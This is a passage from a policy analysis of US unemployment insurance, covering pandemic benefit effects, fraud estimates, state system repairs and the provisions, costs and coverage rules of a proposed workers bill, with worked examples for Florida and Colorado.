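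Holzer, Hubbard and Strain (2021) reached a less favorable conclusion in *Did Pandemic Unemployment Benefits Reduce Employment?* Using the government's monthly household survey, they estimated that the early cutoff raised the job-finding rate among unemployed people of prime working age by about two-thirds. They also calculated that if every state had ended the programs in June, the national unemployment rate in July and August would have been about 0.3 percentage points lower, or roughly half a million fewer unemployed people.

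The two estimates are closer than they look. Only a minority of unemployed people find work in any given month, so even a two-thirds increase in that share leaves most of them without a job. The household survey reaches few unemployed people in any one state, which makes its estimates noisy. The bank records cover many more people, but mainly lower-income users of a financial app.

Neither study isolates the effect of the $300 supplement. Most of the withdrawing states also ended Pandemic Unemployment Assistance and the added weeks of benefits, so many claimants lost all their benefits. That gave them a much stronger incentive to work than losing only the supplement would have, yet it led only a modest number of people to take jobs within two months. Benefits did keep some people from working in 2021, but the cutoff reduced households' benefit income by far more than it raised their earnings.

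### How much went to fraud

GAO's first estimate of pandemic unemployment fraud was a rough one of more than $60 billion. GAO applied the low end of the Labor Department's estimated fraud rate for regular benefits in 2021 to all pandemic unemployment spending. The method assumed that the new programs were no easier to cheat than the regular one, and GAO warned readers to treat the result with caution.

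In September 2023, GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023) estimated fraud at $100 billion to $135 billion for April 2020 to May 2023, or 11 to 15 percent of all benefits, replacing the earlier estimate. This time the auditors checked the recipients of a sample of actual payments against other federal databases. They then used statistical methods, including a model of claims and economic conditions, to estimate fraud across all 53 state and territorial programs. A payment counted as fraudulent only if the recipient was dead or the payment had more than one warning sign, and staff reviewed the sampled cases by hand, as The Washington Times (2023) reported.

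The Labor Department replied that the total was probably too high. Another objection in the Times was that GAO had extrapolated from a small sample and should have called the result an estimate of "fraud risk". That complaint about precision is reasonable, but it does little to improve the program's reputation, since the older and cruder method had already produced an estimate of $60 billion.

Some Republicans cite a higher number. *Pandemic Unemployment Fraud Estimates Double to $100-135 Billion*, a release from the House Ways and Means Committee's Republican majority, cites outside experts who put fraud at $400 billion, which would be more than 40 percent of everything the system paid. The Labor Department found a lower rate than that even in the worst of the emergency programs, and its rate counted improper payments of every kind, including honest mistakes.

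That program, Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, had an improper payment rate of 35.9 percent, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Labor Department Report Finds Pandemic Unemployment Program Had a Staggering 36 Percent* (2023). The institute, a conservative think tank, has been one of the most persistent critics of the pandemic benefits. An improper payment is one that an agency should not have made, made in the wrong amount, or can't show was correct. The category therefore includes both fraud and payments to eligible freelancers whose paperwork was incomplete.

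Self-certification made it easy to steal benefits under someone else's name. States can check claims for regular benefits against wage records and with the former employer, but they could do neither for self-employed applicants. The Labor Department's inspector general regarded self-certification as a fundamental flaw, according to AEI's *Despite Staggering Improper Payments, New Labor Department Report Calls for Reviving Pandemic*.

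AEI also points to a California report from September 2020, which found that people on regular benefits were almost five times as likely to leave the rolls in a given week as people on the new program. Fraud would produce that pattern, because people making fraudulent claims don't stop claiming when they find work. The pattern would also appear if the pandemic kept hairdressers and wedding photographers out of work long after factories had reopened.

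States also had trouble closing the gap after they found it. According to GAO, a state that checked new applicants more strictly but did not recheck claims it had already approved could remain exposed to fraud, because it kept paying the earlier fraudulent claims.

By May 2023, states had reported $5.3 billion in fraudulent overpayments and recovered $1.2 billion of it, according to GAO. The recovered money is about 1% of what GAO estimates criminals took.

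### What states have repaired by 2026

GAO added unemployment insurance to its list of high-risk federal programs in June 2022, outside the normal schedule for updating the list. States have made the most progress in defending against identity theft. Most now verify applicants' identities before paying, either for everyone or for claims that look risky, according to the National Academy of Social Insurance's *State Approaches to Unemployment Insurance Program Integrity Brief* (2026). The academy, a research organization, concludes that this has dramatically reduced payments to identity thieves. It also found large differences among states in staff and technology, and states told it they need continuing money just to maintain their current controls.

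Computer systems have improved more slowly. In June 2023, 34 of 53 states and territories still ran their benefit system, their tax system or both on outdated technology, according to Nextgov/FCW's *States need federal standards for tech used in unemployment programs, GAO says* (2023). Of eight states that GAO studied closely, six were still replacing systems up to 50 years old. Each expected to spend $35 million to $85 million over two to seven years. A state that starts replacing its system when a recession begins will therefore finish after the recession has ended.

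Federal money for the work has been unreliable. Congress provided funds in 2021, and the Labor Department had allocated about $1.4 billion in grants by July 2023. But that June's debt ceiling deal had already taken back hundreds of millions of dollars, which GAO said would hurt fraud prevention, according to Route Fifty's *Pandemic unemployment insurance fraud could have cost $135B, says government watchdog* (2023). Members of Congress who had condemned the fraud of 2020 voted for the deal. In May 2025, the department also canceled modernization grants to states because they no longer matched its priorities (Alms, *Labor cancels unemployment modernization grants for states*, 2025).

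Improper unemployment insurance payments fell from more than $78 billion in fiscal 2021 to about $5.6 billion in fiscal 2025, almost entirely because the pandemic programs ended. The improper payment rate is more informative. It was still 14.9 percent, the ninth highest among the 19 federal programs with rates above 10 percent, according to Miller's *Improper payments rose to $183B in 2025* (2026). Miller names outdated state technology as one of the most common causes. The Labor Department's inspector general is reviewing how states used $204 million in modernization money.

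Identity checks can't fix many of the remaining problems. They stop a criminal from claiming benefits in a bookkeeper's name, but they don't help an agency find out whether the real bookkeeper quit, skipped the required job search or went back to work two weeks ago.

The Trump administration has mostly responded by pressuring states and claimants. In June 2026 the Labor Department told states to combat fraud, waste and abuse or face penalties (ABC News, *US tells states to deal with unemployment fraud*, 2026). The administration has also proposed a rule that would make claimants search for more jobs each week (CBS News, *Trump administration proposes stricter work search rules to qualify for unemployment benefits*, 2026). Stricter search rules give agencies more to verify, so they could raise the improper payment rate even if no claimant behaves worse.

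In May 2025, GAO listed 12 priority recommendations for the department, not all of which concerned unemployment insurance. The department had carried out two of them by June 2026, according to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026).

### From the pandemic to the workers bill

Wyden and Bennet published their first draft overhaul in April 2021, while the emergency programs were still running. Wyden said the system failed because it had been "neglected and sabotaged" for years, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Wyden, Bennet Unveil Unemployment Insurance Overhaul* (2021).

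That September, Wyden and Bennet introduced a narrower bill, the *Unemployment Insurance Improvement Act*, with Senator Sherrod Brown. They wrote it to fit into Build Back Better, President Biden's large social spending package, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Wyden, Bennet, Brown Introduce Bill to Provide Down Payment on Unemployment Insurance* (2021). The package stalled in the Senate, and the unemployment reform never became law.

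Wyden brought the full proposal back in October 2023 as the *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act*, with Don Beyer of Virginia as its sponsor in the House. Beyer argued that without permanent reform the country was "just as unprepared" for a major crisis as it had been before the pandemic. The Senate sent the bill to the Finance Committee the same day, and the legislative record shows no action after that. Wyden, then the committee's chairman, could have scheduled a vote, but none of his co-sponsors was a Republican, and the bill had little chance of getting the 60 votes it needed to advance in the full Senate.

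Wyden found more bipartisan support for improving how unemployment insurance is run than for raising benefits. In July 2024 he and Mike Crapo of Idaho, then the senior Republican on the Senate Finance Committee, introduced a bill with 10 other senators to fight fraud and improve access for eligible workers, according to the committee's *Wyden, Crapo Lead Introduction of Bipartisan Bill to Improve Unemployment Insurance* (2024). The bill would have given prosecutors 10 years instead of five to bring pandemic fraud cases, and let states forgive some overpayments to people who had made honest mistakes.

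Wyden introduced the larger bill again in July 2025, and the workers bill follows it closely.

| Subject | 2025 bill | Workers bill |
|---|---|---|
| Regular benefits | 18 sections, including a 26-week minimum and 75 percent wage replacement up to the state's cap | Sections with the same 18 headings, plus one on suitable work |
| Extended benefits | Up to 52 more weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5 percent | Kept |
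| Jobseeker allowance | $250 a week for people outside the regular system | Kept as a separate title |
| Transition wages and scholarships | None | Added |
| Earned income credit | None | Added |
| Deadline for states to change their laws | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |

The details of the earlier bill come from the Office of Sen. Michael Bennet's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary* (2025). Blake confirms that the 52 weeks remain. Legally, "suitable work" means a job that a claimant can't turn down without risking benefits.

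Each main part of the proposals responds to events in 2020. The jobseeker allowance would be a permanent replacement for Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, and the extended benefits would start without a vote in Congress. The 2025 bill also included the percentage formula that Democrats had failed to get from Scalia. In a public health emergency or major disaster, the federal government would raise benefits to 100 percent of former wages. The workers bill has a section with the same heading as that provision, "Emergency enhanced unemployment compensation".

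Wyden's best argument for acting early is that states could prepare for such a formula before the next emergency, whereas in 2020 they had only days.

Critics worry most about the pandemic programs that Wyden wants to make permanent. AEI's *Pandemic Unemployment Fraud in Context* (2024) puts improper payments during the pandemic at $191 billion or more and describes organized crime groups stealing from state systems. RealClearPolicy's *Up to $135 Billion in Pandemic Unemployment Fraud and Still Counting* (2023) argues that official totals keep rising. Critics argue that if a benefit for people without employers was the easiest one to steal, Congress should hesitate before creating another.

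Some of the pandemic fraud happened because the programs were rushed, and a permanent program could start with identity checks that most states lacked in 2020. But states would still have no employer to confirm a freelancer's claim. The 2025 version of the jobseeker allowance would have relied partly on tax information, including for an income limit, but state agencies said in 2020 that they didn't have people's tax records. Every state's unemployment agency would need to be connected to those records.

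Critics could also point out that none of the workers bill's 33 section headings mentions computer systems, fraud prevention or money for administration, although the bill would ask states to run several new or heavily revised benefits. Wyden's 2024 bill with Crapo dealt with some of those problems, and Congress would probably need to pass something like it alongside the workers bill for the new benefits to arrive on time.

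## Larger and longer regular benefits in every state

Title I of the workers bill would guarantee 26 weeks of regular benefits in every state. It would also require states to replace three quarters of most workers' former pay and to stop capping benefits far below local wages.

### Three rules on length and amount

Section 101, which sets the 26-week minimum, also bans formulas that give some claimants fewer weeks. Many states that already offer up to 26 weeks use such formulas. They cap a person's total benefits at a fraction of base-period earnings, often about a third, so someone who worked only part of the year runs out early. Under the draft text from the U.S. Senate Finance Committee, anyone who qualifies could collect up to 26 times their weekly benefit amount.

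Under Section 102, the state would divide the worker's earnings in the highest-earning quarter of the base period by 13 and pay at least 75 percent of the result each week. The common formula today replaces 50 percent. States already collect quarterly wage records from employers, so they should find this much easier to program than the individual supplements they rejected in 2020.

Under section 103, a state could still cap the weekly payment, but at no less than two thirds of the state's average weekly wage. The Secretary of Labor would determine that wage as of October 1 each year, and the resulting cap would apply to claims starting from the following January. Caps would therefore keep up with wages without a vote in the legislature.

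Suppose a paralegal earned $1,200 a week, or $15,600 in the best quarter. Dividing 75 percent of that by 13 gives a weekly benefit of $900. If the state's average weekly wage is also $1,200, the state may cap benefits as low as $800. At that cap, the paralegal would receive $800 a week, or $20,800 over 26 weeks. The bookkeeper who earned $1,000 a week would receive the full 75 percent, or $750, instead of the $500 that the common formula gives.

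At its minimum, the cap would reduce benefits for workers who earn more than eight ninths of the state's average wage. High salaries raise the average, so more than half of workers probably earn less than that threshold and would get the full 75 percent. Someone earning twice the average wage would get a third of their former pay.

Workers pay Social Security and Medicare taxes of 7.65 percent on wages but not on unemployment benefits, so a 75 percent replacement rate would replace more than 75 percent of their pay after those taxes. The bookkeeper's $750 would replace about 81 percent.

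Seasonal workers would gain the most from the combined rules. A roofer who earned $1,200 a week for 20 weeks, including one full quarter, made $24,000 in the base period. A state that limits total benefits to a third of earnings would pay at most $8,000. With an $800 weekly cap, the workers bill would allow $20,800, nearly as much as the roofer earned in the base period. The roofer would still have to look for work and accept a suitable job, but allowing benefits so close to total earnings is a weak point in the design. Wyden could fix it by basing the weekly amount on two quarters instead of one.

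Under the draft, the 26-week minimum and the 75 percent formula would apply to weeks of unemployment from the January 1, 2028 deadline, even if the claim began earlier. But the higher cap would apply only to claims that start on or after that date. A person laid off in December 2027 in a low-benefit state could therefore get the extra weeks but remain under the old cap, unless the state raised it for everyone.

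### Florida and Colorado

Florida has some of the lowest benefits in the country. It replaces half of a worker's pay up to $275 a week, a cap that dates from the 1990s, and pays for 12 weeks when unemployment is low. Section 103 would raise the cap to about $867, based on the state's average weekly wage of roughly $1,300 in 2024.

Colorado, the home state of co-sponsor Michael Bennet, is much more generous. It generally replaces 60 percent of pay for up to 26 weeks. Its maximum weekly payment rose to $844 in July 2025, or 55 percent of the state's average weekly earnings. That implies average earnings of about $1,535 a week, so the proposal would require a maximum payment of at least about $1,023.

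The table shows the weekly benefit for people who worked steadily all year, with the maximum total in parentheses. The proposed amounts use the same 2024 wage levels, so actual amounts in 2028 would be higher.

| Former weekly pay | Florida now | Florida under the bill | Colorado now | Colorado under the bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $250 ($3,000) | $375 ($9,750) | $300 ($7,800) | $375 ($9,750) |
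| $1,200 | $275 ($3,300) | $867 ($22,500) | $720 ($18,700) | $900 ($23,400) |
| $2,000 | $275 ($3,300) | $867 ($22,500) | $844 ($21,900) | $1,023 ($26,600) |

The most the paralegal earning $1,200 a week could receive would rise almost sevenfold in Florida and by a quarter in Colorado. Florida would still pay well-paid workers less than Colorado would, because its average wage is lower, but both states would treat a worker earning $500 a week the same.

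The Florida figures also show why Wyden needs section 103. If Congress passed only the 75 percent formula, Florida could keep its $275 cap. Anyone who had earned more than $367 a week would then get less than 75 percent of their wages, and the paralegal's weekly check would not change.

### The first week and the dependents' allowance

Section 108 would end the unpaid waiting week, which would mainly help people who find work quickly. Someone out of work for five weeks would receive five payments instead of four, while someone who uses up all 26 weeks would collect the same total, one week sooner. Colorado met the conditions in its own law for dropping its waiting week in 2025.

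Ending the waiting week wouldn't make agencies process claims faster. If a former employer disputes the reason for a layoff, the claimant could still wait a month for the first payment, though it would include benefits for the first week.

Section 115 provides a dependents' allowance. The 2025 Senate bill set it at $25 a week for each dependent, rising with consumer prices, with no limit on the number of dependents. Dependents included children under 18, full-time students under 24, disabled relatives in the claimant's care, older relatives in the household who don't work, and a spouse with neither a job nor unemployment benefits. A claimant with two children and a qualifying spouse would receive an extra $75 a week, or $1,950 over 26 weeks.

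The allowance would help low-paid parents most relative to their wages. For a parent who had earned $500 a week, a $75 allowance would raise benefits from 75 to 90 percent of former wages. With five dependents, benefits would reach 100 percent, so returning to the same job would bring no immediate financial gain.

The 2025 bill authorized states to pay the allowance from their own unemployment funds and did not provide for federal reimbursement, although Sen. Michael Bennet's office described it as a federal benefit in its summary of the bill. Under the bill's wording, the allowance would be another cost for employers in each state.

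### Full pay in an emergency

Section 118 of the 2025 bill did commit federal money for emergencies. The Treasury would pay, without a spending limit, both the difference between the normal 75 percent rate and the emergency rate of 100 percent and the states' extra administrative costs. Federal programs such as food assistance would not count the extra money when deciding whether a family qualifies.

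The state's cap would still apply, so "100 percent" would be true only for people with below-average pay. These are the weekly amounts in a state with an $800 cap:

| Former weekly pay | Normal benefit | Emergency benefit | Federal addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600 | $450 | $600 | $150 |
| $1,000 | $750 | $800 | $50 |
| $1,200 | $800 | $800 | $0 |

This avoids the main oddity of the $600 pandemic supplement, which paid most claimants more than their old wages. But it would do nothing for many middle-income workers. The paralegal, for example, would get no extra help in another pandemic unless the state set a cap above the minimum.

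The 2025 bill defined an emergency broadly, to include any public health emergency that the federal government had declared for the state or the whole country. The government declared the opioid crisis a nationwide public health emergency in October 2017 and was still renewing that declaration in 2025. Under the bill's wording, every state would have been in an emergency period for all of those years, and the Treasury would have paid the addition on ordinary layoffs.

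The definition also included major disasters and emergencies declared by the president. Presidents often issue these declarations after storms that damage only a few counties, but the bill applied the higher rate to the entire state, so a worker laid off 300 miles from the storm would qualify. Congress could limit the rule to affected areas or to emergencies that raise unemployment.

Layoffs caused by AI would not count as an emergency on their own. Workers who lost their jobs to AI would get the higher rate only during a separate emergency in their state, such as a hurricane or an epidemic.

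### The earned income credit

Title V has a single section, on how unemployment benefits count toward the earned income credit. This tax credit adds to the earnings of low-paid workers and can pay out more than a family owes in income tax. It rises with earnings at first, levels off and then shrinks as income grows.

Unemployment benefits currently don't count as earnings, so they can't increase a person's credit, but they do count as income, which can reduce it. A single parent of one child who earned $6,000 early in 2026, lost the job and then collected $9,000 in benefits would get a credit of $2,040, or 34 percent of earnings, the rate at this level. If the benefits counted as earnings, the parent would get the maximum of about $4,400.

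Counting benefits as earnings would help people who lost their jobs early in the year. It would do little for a parent who had already earned $20,000, because that is enough for the full credit. That parent would gain more if benefits stopped counting as income. The title of this part, "Tax fairness for displaced workers", suggests a change of this kind, which would reduce federal tax revenue. But families usually receive the credit after filing a tax return the following year, so it would not help them pay rent in the month after a layoff.

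### How much money the states have

Each state keeps its payroll tax revenue in a trust fund, which it is supposed to build up in good years and spend in bad ones. Benefit payments can double or triple in a recession, so the size of the balance alone is a poor guide to whether the fund can cover one.

The U.S. Department of Labor therefore compares the balance with what the state paid out in past downturns. It divides the balance by all wages paid in the state that year to get the reserve ratio. It then divides each year's benefits by that year's wages, averages the three highest results of the past 20 years, and divides the reserve ratio by that average. A state with $200 billion in wages and $2.4 billion in its fund has a reserve ratio of 1.2 percent. If benefits averaged 1.5 percent of wages in its three worst years, the state scores 0.8, meaning the fund could cover a little under ten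 months of benefits at that level.

The recommended minimum is 1.0, or one full year. According to the U.S. Department of Labor, only 18 of 53 states and territories met it at the start of 2026, compared with 31 at the start of 2020. Most states are therefore less prepared for a recession than they were before the pandemic, even though unemployment has been low for years. The department expected the funds to hold a combined $64.9 billion, net of debt, at the end of September 2026 and $132.4 billion five years later.

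Several states were already charging employers more or preparing to. Colorado kept a surcharge in 2026 to rebuild its fund, which held about $1.2 billion at the end of 2025. The Washington Employment Security Department's *March 2026 Unemployment Insurance Trust Fund Forecast* (2026) projected that the state's fund would cover only 6.7 months of benefits that September. That shortfall triggers an additional tax on employers in 2027, which the department expected to continue through 2029. Washington's employers would already be paying extra for current benefits when the new rules took effect.

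In Massachusetts, another state with high benefits, the system pays out more than it collects, according to the Massachusetts Taxpayers Foundation's *Now is the Time* (2026). The Wisconsin Department of Workforce Development (2026) reported that the state's fund had a record balance but was still below the recommended minimum. Wisconsin also expected $0.9 million less in federal money to run its program in fiscal 2026 than it received in 2004, before adjustment for inflation.

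California is in the worst position. It and the Virgin Islands together owed the federal government $20.98 billion at the end of fiscal 2025, nearly all of it California's. California borrowed this money while capping benefits at $450 a week, and Section 103 would raise that cap to more than $1,100. The debt also adds to the federal tax that the state's employers pay, though Equifax's *Outlook for Potential Federal and State Unemployment Insurance Tax Rates in 2026* notes that the Labor Department has historically waived the largest possible addition.

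Higher benefits would make every state's fund weaker than its official score indicates, because the score is based on the cost of past recessions. If benefits rose by 60 percent, a state with a score of 1.0 could cover about seven and a half months of a typical recession instead of twelve. The score would not fully reflect the increase until the state had paid the higher benefits through several bad years.

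### A rough estimate of the cost

Neither the Senate Finance Committee's announcement of the workers bill nor Bennet's summary of the 2025 bill includes a cost estimate. A rough estimate is possible for an ordinary year. Miller's figures for fiscal 2025, $5.6 billion in improper payments at a rate of 14.9 percent, imply that states paid about $38 billion in benefits.

The workers bill might raise the average replacement rate from around 40 percent, its level before the pandemic, to about 65 percent, since most people would get 75 percent and better-paid workers would get less. If the same people claimed for the same number of weeks, annual spending would rise from $38 billion to about $62 billion. The additional $24 billion is about $160 a year for each of the roughly 150 million workers in the system.

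The real cost would probably be higher, because the estimate leaves out the additional weeks in states such as Florida, payment for the first week, the dependents' allowance and the people whom other parts of title I would newly cover. More eligible people would also apply if benefits were worth more. All of these costs would grow in a recession as claims rose.

Some people would also take longer to find work, though the studies of the temporary pandemic supplement are a weak guide to how much longer. The average claim lasts about 15 weeks, and if a permanent 75 percent rate added one more, spending would rise by roughly another $4 billion a year. Part of that spending could be worthwhile, because people who can afford to keep looking may find jobs that make better use of their skills.

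The necessary increase in the tax rate depends on how much of each worker's pay a state taxes. Florida taxes only the first $7,000, so raising $160 per worker there would require increasing the average tax rate by 2.3 percentage points. Colorado taxed the first $30,600 in 2026 and would need an increase of about half a point. Florida's small tax base is also hard on low-wage employers, because at the same tax rate, a company owes as much for a part-time cashier who earns $7,000 as for an executive. Over time, companies would probably pass some of the cost on to workers through smaller raises.

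As a partial solution, the Niskanen Center, a think tank, recommends that states tie the taxable amount to a stable share of the average wage, so that revenue grows as wages and benefits do. This would suit the workers bill, because section 103 ties the cap on benefits to average wages but doesn't change the taxable amount. A state that kept that amount fixed would have to keep raising its tax rates. Indexing would make the funds more stable, but employers would still pay for the higher benefits.

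### Whether Congress should decide

The other main objection is that states should choose their own benefits because their employers pay for them. Florida deliberately keeps its benefit period short when jobs are plentiful, on the theory that people then need less time to find work. It adds a week for each half-point that unemployment rises above 5 percent, up to 23 weeks. Its legislature has also chosen low taxes on employers over larger benefits, and voters who dislike that choice can elect different legislators.

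Supporters can answer that states compete for employers, so each has a reason to keep benefits low even if most voters would prefer better insurance. A federal minimum would prevent states from undercutting each other by going below it. States could still replace more than 75 percent of pay or set higher caps, and each cap would depend on the state's own wages, so Mississippi would not have to match payments in Massachusetts.

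Republicans have overridden state discretion too. Their July 2025 budget law bars states from paying unemployment benefits to people who earned $1 million or more, a change the Congressional Research Service covers in its review of the system. However, that rule saves states a little money, while title I would cost them a great deal, and a federal rule is easier to defend when states don't have to raise taxes to follow it.

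When the senators introduced the 2023 version, Michele Evermore of The Century Foundation, a progressive think tank, cited a bipartisan commission's 1996 recommendations in support, according to the Senate Finance Committee (2023). The commission recommended a cap of two thirds of the average wage, as in section 103. But it asked states to replace at least half of lost earnings, rather than the three quarters in section 102, so its recommendations support the cap much better than the replacement rate.

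For a worker like the paralegal who uses every available week, the new rules would cost Florida about $19,200 more than it pays now. If Florida refused to comply, its employers would lose a federal tax credit worth $378 per worker. Refusing would cost employers less than complying only if at least one worker in 51 drew the full additional amount every year, or a larger number drew part of it. That is unlikely when unemployment is near 4 percent, but it could happen in a severe recession. Even then, the legislature would have good reason to comply, because Florida would also lose its federal money for running the program if it refused.

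Congress could weaken both objections by paying part of the increase for the first few years, especially in states whose benefits have to rise the most. The workers bill would already have the federal government pay the full cost of extended benefits. Paying even half of the estimated increase in regular benefits would cost about $12 billion a year, and Wyden would need to raise that money from a source other than the state payroll tax.

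## Coverage for gig, part-time and other excluded workers

Most unemployed people don't receive unemployment benefits, so higher benefits wouldn't help them. Between 1.5 and 2 million people claim benefits in an ordinary week, and 6.9 million were unemployed in November 2026, so roughly 22 to 29 percent of unemployed people get payments. The true share is probably a little lower, because some claimants work part-time and the government's survey counts them as employed.

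Typically, only about half of unemployed people have lost a job. The rest quit, returned to the labor market or are looking for a first job, and few of them get regular benefits. Among those who did lose a job, some earned too little to qualify, worked as contractors or have used up their benefits, and others never apply. Title I of the workers bill would loosen many of the eligibility rules, and title IV would create a jobseeker allowance for people who still wouldn't qualify.

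### Part-time work and short work histories

Some states pay benefits only to people looking for full-time work. Section 104 of the U.S. Senate draft would require those states to cover people seeking at least 20 hours a week, or half their usual hours if that is less. Someone who used to work 30 hours a week could look for a 15-hour job and still collect benefits.

The same section would let claimants keep more of what they earn part-time. Suppose a shop manager earned $800 a week, gets a $600 benefit under the bill's 75 percent formula and finds part-time work that pays $300. The state would have to ignore earnings up to a third of the benefit, or $200. If it deducted the other $100 from the benefit, it would pay $500, bringing the manager's total income to $800, the same as before the layoff. This would happen to anyone below the state's cap, because a third of a benefit worth 75 percent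 of former pay is the other 25 percent.

The drawback is that, with dollar-for-dollar deductions, the manager's total income would be $800 whether the part-time job paid $200, $599 or anything in between. If the job paid $600, the total would fall to $600, because section 104 guarantees partial benefits only to people who earn less than their weekly benefit amount. A state could remove that drop by paying partial benefits until earnings reach $800.

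Section 105 would require states to count more recent work for people who would otherwise be ineligible, using four quarters that include the latest completed one. A person who started a first job in July 2026 and lost it in November could count their pay from July through September. People who already qualify on older, lower earnings would have no right to have their newer earnings counted.

Workers who took unpaid or low-paid leave for medical, parental or caregiving reasons, or who were too ill to work, could also go back at least four more quarters to find qualifying wages. A nurse who spent most of a year on leave caring for a parent and then lost her job could qualify on what she earned before the leave.

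The best guide to the rest of title I is the matching sections of Wyden's previous version, the U.S. Senate's *UI Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025* (2025). The committee's October announcement mentions only that the new draft would cover more types of workers, so Wyden may have changed some of the details below.

The 2025 version of section 112 would let people qualify with $1,000 of earnings in their best quarter and $1,500 over the base period. A cashier paid $15 an hour would reach $1,500 after 100 hours of work. Someone who had earned only the minimum would receive about $58 a week.

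Federal law lets states exclude students who work for the college they attend and some who work as part of a course. Section 114 of the 2025 bill would remove both exclusions, so a campus job could count toward the $1,500.

### Quitting, strikes and reduced hours

Each state now decides which reasons for quitting count as good cause, and Section 106 would set a national minimum. Under the 2025 version, people could collect benefits after leaving a job to care for an ill relative, to follow a spouse whose job had moved, or because they had lost child care and couldn't reasonably arrange a replacement. They would also qualify if they quit because the employer moved the workplace beyond commuting distance or the work was unusually dangerous. Workers who quit because they reasonably believed the employer was breaking laws on pay, hours, harassment or discrimination would qualify without first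 winning a case against the employer.

Section 107 would protect people who leave a job because of domestic violence, sexual assault, stalking or harassment, including when the victim is a family or household member. States would have to accept a sworn statement and identification as evidence. This standard is low enough to let some false claims through, but a stricter one would exclude victims who never went to the police.

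Temporary workers can lose benefits under current rules if they finish an assignment and don't ask the staffing agency for another. Section 109 would treat the end of an assignment as a layoff even if the worker hadn't asked for another.

Section 116 would require states to pay unemployment benefits to workers whose employer had locked them out, and to workers in a dispute that the employer caused by breaking a labor contract or an employment law. Employees who are not taking part in a dispute, financing it or directly interested in it could also collect benefits. Workers on an ordinary strike for higher pay would not qualify under this rule.

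Teachers and lecturers generally can't collect benefits over the summer if their school has given them reasonable assurance of work in the fall. If the school then offered no job, Section 117 of the 2025 bill would entitle them to retroactive benefits for the summer, but only for the weeks in which they had filed a claim on time. To receive the full amount, a lecturer would therefore have to keep filing claims all summer, even while expecting the state to reject them.

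Section 111 would help employers avoid layoffs through work sharing, in which a company cuts everyone's hours and the state pays each worker part of a normal unemployment benefit. An office with five bookkeepers earning $1,000 a week could cut each one's hours by 20 percent instead of laying one off. Each would then get $800 in wages and 20 percent of a $750 benefit, or $950 in total. The 2025 bill would require every state to offer such a program, let employers file the weekly claims, and allow cuts of up to 80 percent of working hours, up from 60 percent now. If AI took over a fifth of the bookkeepers' work, work sharing could keep all five employed while they look for other jobs or the company finds other work for them.

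Section 110 would require every state to offer self-employment assistance, which pays unemployed people an allowance while they start a business.

Section 119 covers suitable work, but it is unclear which job offers claimants could refuse. The 2025 bill's rules for regular benefits have no matching section, and the committee's announcement doesn't describe this one. The closest precedent is the 2025 jobseeker allowance, whose recipients could refuse work that was unsafe, too far away, outside their experience and training, or much worse in pay or conditions than similar local work. If section 119 follows that model, a bookkeeper could refuse a warehouse job. That makes sense while other companies are hiring bookkeepers, but it would be harder to defend if software had eliminated most of the openings.

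### Whether gig workers are employees

Section 113, on employee status, could bring more people into unemployment insurance than any other part of title I. Companies pay unemployment tax for employees but not for independent contractors, so a contractor who loses work usually has no insured earnings. The 2025 Senate bill would make every state use what lawyers call the ABC test. A worker would count as an employee unless all three of these conditions were true:

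- A. The worker is free from the company's control and direction, both under the contract and in practice.
- B. The work is outside the usual course of the company's business.
- C. The worker customarily runs an independent business of the same kind.

A plumber who repairs a bakery's sink easily qualifies as a contractor, but someone who bakes its bread fails condition B. Drivers for a ride-hailing app choose their own hours, which helps the company meet condition A. The company can also argue that it meets condition B because it sells software and the drivers sell the rides. But passengers pay the company for transportation, and few drivers run a separate taxi business, so most drivers would probably count as employees.

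Many states use some version of this test for unemployment insurance. In some of them, condition B is easier because a worker can also meet it by working away from the company's premises. In 2020, California voters passed Proposition 22, which exempted app drivers from the state's test. Under the 2025 wording, California would still have to cover those drivers or risk its employers losing their federal tax credit.

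A large app company could afford the tax. At a state rate of 3 percent, it would owe $210 a year for a driver in Florida and up to $918 in Colorado, which taxes more of each worker's pay. Section 113 would apply only to unemployment insurance, so it wouldn't entitle drivers to a minimum wage or overtime. But companies probably worry less about the tax than about courts and legislatures going on to treat drivers as employees under minimum wage and overtime laws too.

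Some members of Congress want to make it easier to classify workers as contractors. Representative Kevin Kiley of California introduced a bill in February 2025 that would set a two-part federal test, according to congress.wiki's *Modern Worker Empowerment Act*. A worker would be a contractor if the company didn't exercise significant control over how the work was done and the worker faced the opportunities and risks of running a business. Courts couldn't treat deadlines, required insurance or safety rules as signs of employment. App drivers would be much more likely to count as contractors under Kiley's test than under Wyden's, because Kiley's has no equivalent of condition B. But Kiley's bill concerns federal labor law, so Congress could in principle pass both, and a driver could be a contractor for overtime and an employee for unemployment insurance.

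An earlier House proposal would have given more weight to the contracts workers sign. Rebecca Dixon, executive director of the National Employment Law Project, objected in its *Statement in response to the introduction of the Worker Flexibility and Choice Act* that companies could require workers to sign away basic rights. Drivers who need the income can't negotiate an app's terms, so a signature is poor evidence that they chose to go without insurance. Under condition A of Wyden's test, a contract alone wouldn't determine a worker's status.

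The objection to the ABC test is stronger for freelancers who really run their own businesses. A writer with ten clients fails condition B when working for a magazine, because publishing articles is the magazine's business. The magazine would then have to pay unemployment tax for the writer, or it might stop buying freelance work. California had this problem after it adopted the test more widely, and in 2020 its legislature added exemptions for writers, musicians and other professions. The 2025 clause has no exemptions for particular occupations. Wyden could add some, but each would give companies another category to put their workers in.

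The Fulcrum's *Gig Workers Need a Portable Safety Net* (2026) instead recommends individual security accounts that workers keep as they move between jobs. This would avoid the argument over employment status. But a personal account holds only what someone has paid into it, so a driver who loses work after three months would have very little. Insurance can pay that driver more because it also collects money for many people who never claim.

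### How the jobseeker allowance would work

The Senate Finance Committee announced the workers bill without giving the allowance's amount, duration or income limit. The 2023 and 2025 versions of Wyden's reform set the allowance at $250 a week. The 2025 bill also contains detailed rules for the allowance, but the new draft may have changed them.

Under those rules, applicants would have to be unemployed or partly employed, able to work and looking for a job. Anyone aged 19 or older could apply, as could younger people with a high school diploma and 18-year-olds in foster care. Applicants would not need previous earnings. NELP says the allowance would help people such as recent graduates and those returning to work after caregiving, a long illness or prison.

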